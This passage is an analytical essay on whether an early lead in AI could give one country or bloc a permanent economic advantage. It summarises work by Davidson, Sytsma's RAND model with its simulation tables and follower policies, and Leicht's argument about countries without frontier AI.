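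To stop its technology from spreading, the American government would have to forbid its companies to make many profitable sales. That would make Americans poorer in the short run, and rival Chinese suppliers might take the business. Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to contain its technology. He doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. The most likely cases are a group of allies that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries, and a small group that has seized power and automated the government.

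Technology leaked despite British and Western export bans, which suggests that an AI leader's technology would leak too. The leader's AI might change this by refusing to help anyone copy its designs, or by designing machines too complicated for people to understand. But followers with good AI could use it to help work out how the machines function.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that could be used against some of its own members. If 51 people out of 100 left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep a coalition from forming. The risk would be much smaller for a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

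### Making an economic lead permanent

Even an enormous technological lead might not last once the leader approached technological maturity, because it would have little left to invent and others could catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and materials, others could eventually match its technology but would still have far fewer resources.

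Gaps in technology and wealth usually go together, but here the followers would remain permanently poorer even though their technology would no longer be stagnant in either sense. They could still use the best methods on Earth, provided the owner of everything else allowed it.

A larger economy doesn't automatically let a country dominate others. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't simply impose its wishes there, because North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A large enough technological lead might eventually remove that protection by making it possible to find and disable the weapons. Davidson sets military questions aside, so his argument covers who would have the economic resources to dominate and leaves open whether they would succeed.

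### A lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Tobias Sytsma, offers a way to test when a lead in AI will fade and when it will grow. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in AI keeps widening the income gap and, short of a large outside shock, the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes the leader's resources, whether or not the leader wants to dominate. Such an advantage could result from a decisive strategic advantage or from a modest head start.

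Sytsma's model has two economies and three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Leaving hardware aside, and once any initial head start has ended, the other two gaps change each year as follows:

- change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

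A negative λ₁ means that the technology gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies. A negative λ₂ does the same for deployment. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ how much better AI encourages wider use. If both λs are negative and hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so each gap would close at 20 per cent a year if the other did not exist. The model measures gaps in logarithms, and both start at 0.1, which puts the leader about 10 per cent ahead in each and 22 per cent ahead in income. This assumes investment responds quickly to differences in productivity.

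| β and ρ | βρ | λ₁λ₂ | Both gaps | Leader's income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Shrink by about 10% a year | 1.03 times the follower's |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Grow by about 10% a year | 4.4 times the follower's |

In the second row, the follower copies as well as in the first, and the AI does not improve itself. The leader still pulls away because its AI improves with use faster than the follower can catch up by copying.

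Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also preserve the lead. If income pays for chips and data centres, a richer economy can build more of them, use more AI and learn more from using it. The parameter μ measures how strongly an income lead speeds up investment in hardware. If β is 0.9 and the technology and hardware gaps would each otherwise close at 20 per cent a year, the gap widens when hardware limits the leader's use of AI and μ exceeds about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, that means spending about 3.6 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, around twelve times what he assumes is the current share.

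The third possibility is that λ₁ is positive, which means that the better a country's AI is, the faster the country improves it. A technology gap therefore leads to a larger one. This is what people usually mean by an "intelligence explosion".

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began 3 to 24 months ahead. The table shows the position after 20 years in the case where investment responded quickly.

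| Head start | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to widen, below 100 times | Gap of 100 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

When investment responded slowly, the gap reached 100 times in fewer runs, ranging from 38.8 per cent of runs with the shortest head start to 58.4 per cent with the longest. The share in which the gap tended to close hardly changed. A longer head start therefore made a widening gap larger but did not make widening much more likely.

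In the third column's runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, a much smaller gap than the word "decisive" suggests. To become 100 times as rich as the follower in that period, the leader must grow faster by about 26 percentage points a year. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this ratio, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80. The combination of learning and wider use drove only two, because the leader usually ran short of hardware first.

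These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in five-eighths of the draws. A positive λ₁ means that better AI makes the technology gap self-reinforcing. In this model, that makes the gap widen almost automatically, so no more than about three-eighths of the runs could have converged, whatever the other values were.

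The chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on how likely a positive λ₁ is. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the remaining runs. As a rough correction, someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought a positive λ₁ had a 10 per cent chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, compared with 51 per cent across all the simulations.

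The upper limit of 0.50 is also largely a matter of judgement. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months and that automated research could make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. If only a tenth of the speedup stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2.

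The model has other simplifications that favour extreme results. It keeps the strength of its feedbacks constant however wide the gap becomes, but a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make the gap very large but finite, instead of unlimited. The model also assumes that developers can control their AI and that it can completely replace human workers. He tests the last assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible when AI cannot fully replace workers.

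I find the rule more useful than the percentages because it shows what someone who expects a lasting gap has to argue, which is either that AI will improve itself faster than knowledge spreads, or that learning and reinvestment will together outpace copying. Researchers may eventually be able to measure some of these effects, but they can't yet measure β and ρ. Sytsma varied both from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence for a narrower range.

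### When a follower tries to stop the leader

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Another, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a gap that would otherwise have become 100-fold within 20 years.

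| Policy | Strength | λ₁ positive | λ₁ negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped, especially against self-improving AI. In that case, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if the follower began early enough.

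The contrast between the two columns depends partly on how strong Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by 0.04. Since the positive values ranged up to 0.50, that could turn only about 8 per cent of them negative. A policy that slowed self-improvement much more would presumably work better. The right-hand column also rests on only about 80 runs, which is a separate weakness.

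Denial also looks harder to carry out than to simulate, because the follower would need reliable allies and control of a bottleneck. A poor country that simply bought its AI from the leader would have neither.

### Countries without frontier AI

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in June 2026 that most countries that don't build frontier models would suffer the disruption AI causes while receiving little of the income. He also expects them to depend on foreign companies, or on the governments that regulate those companies, for technology essential to their economies.

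Leicht accepts that a few months' lead may matter little at first. If an American AI system discovers a new material three months before a European one, and a factory takes two years to start making it, the Americans gain almost nothing. As factories become automated, the Americans could make the material, learn from using it and begin improving it before the Europeans had started making it. He expects the gap between leading and open models, about four months when he spoke, to grow because developers could use their best models to build the next ones and stop showing outsiders what those models can do.

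He is mainly concerned with relative power. Europeans might have cheaper goods and better medicine than ever and still no longer be able to refuse an American demand for a military base or a piece of territory.

He thinks the best defence is to control something that stays scarce when intelligence is abundant. AI might design a cancer drug, but someone still has to run the trials and build the plant that makes it. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work and also supply some of the equipment chipmakers need. They could offer American AI companies data centres in return for guaranteed access to the same models American customers get. This strategy is close to Davidson's German example, in which factory owners share in the gains. It would fail if the United States used its AI to rebuild the same industries at home.

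A group of allied countries could instead build their own frontier model. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, which the richest democracies could afford together. He thinks they probably won't, because the investment might never pay for itself and the United States could withhold the chips. Poorer countries don't have this option, though some could sell minerals or energy to the countries building AI systems.

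All these countries would at least use AI. For a pre-AI society that rejected AI or could not get it, the delay would never end. If its income grew at 2.5 per cent a year, the ordinary rate in Latham-Proença's model, it would double every 28 years. An economy growing at 18 per cent would double its income in less than four years, and the ratio of the two incomes would rise almost fivefold each decade. Even 2.5 per cent may be optimistic, because poor countries grow at that rate today partly by adopting methods and machines from richer ones. A pre-AI society could keep doing so only while the outside world still produced technology that worked without AI.
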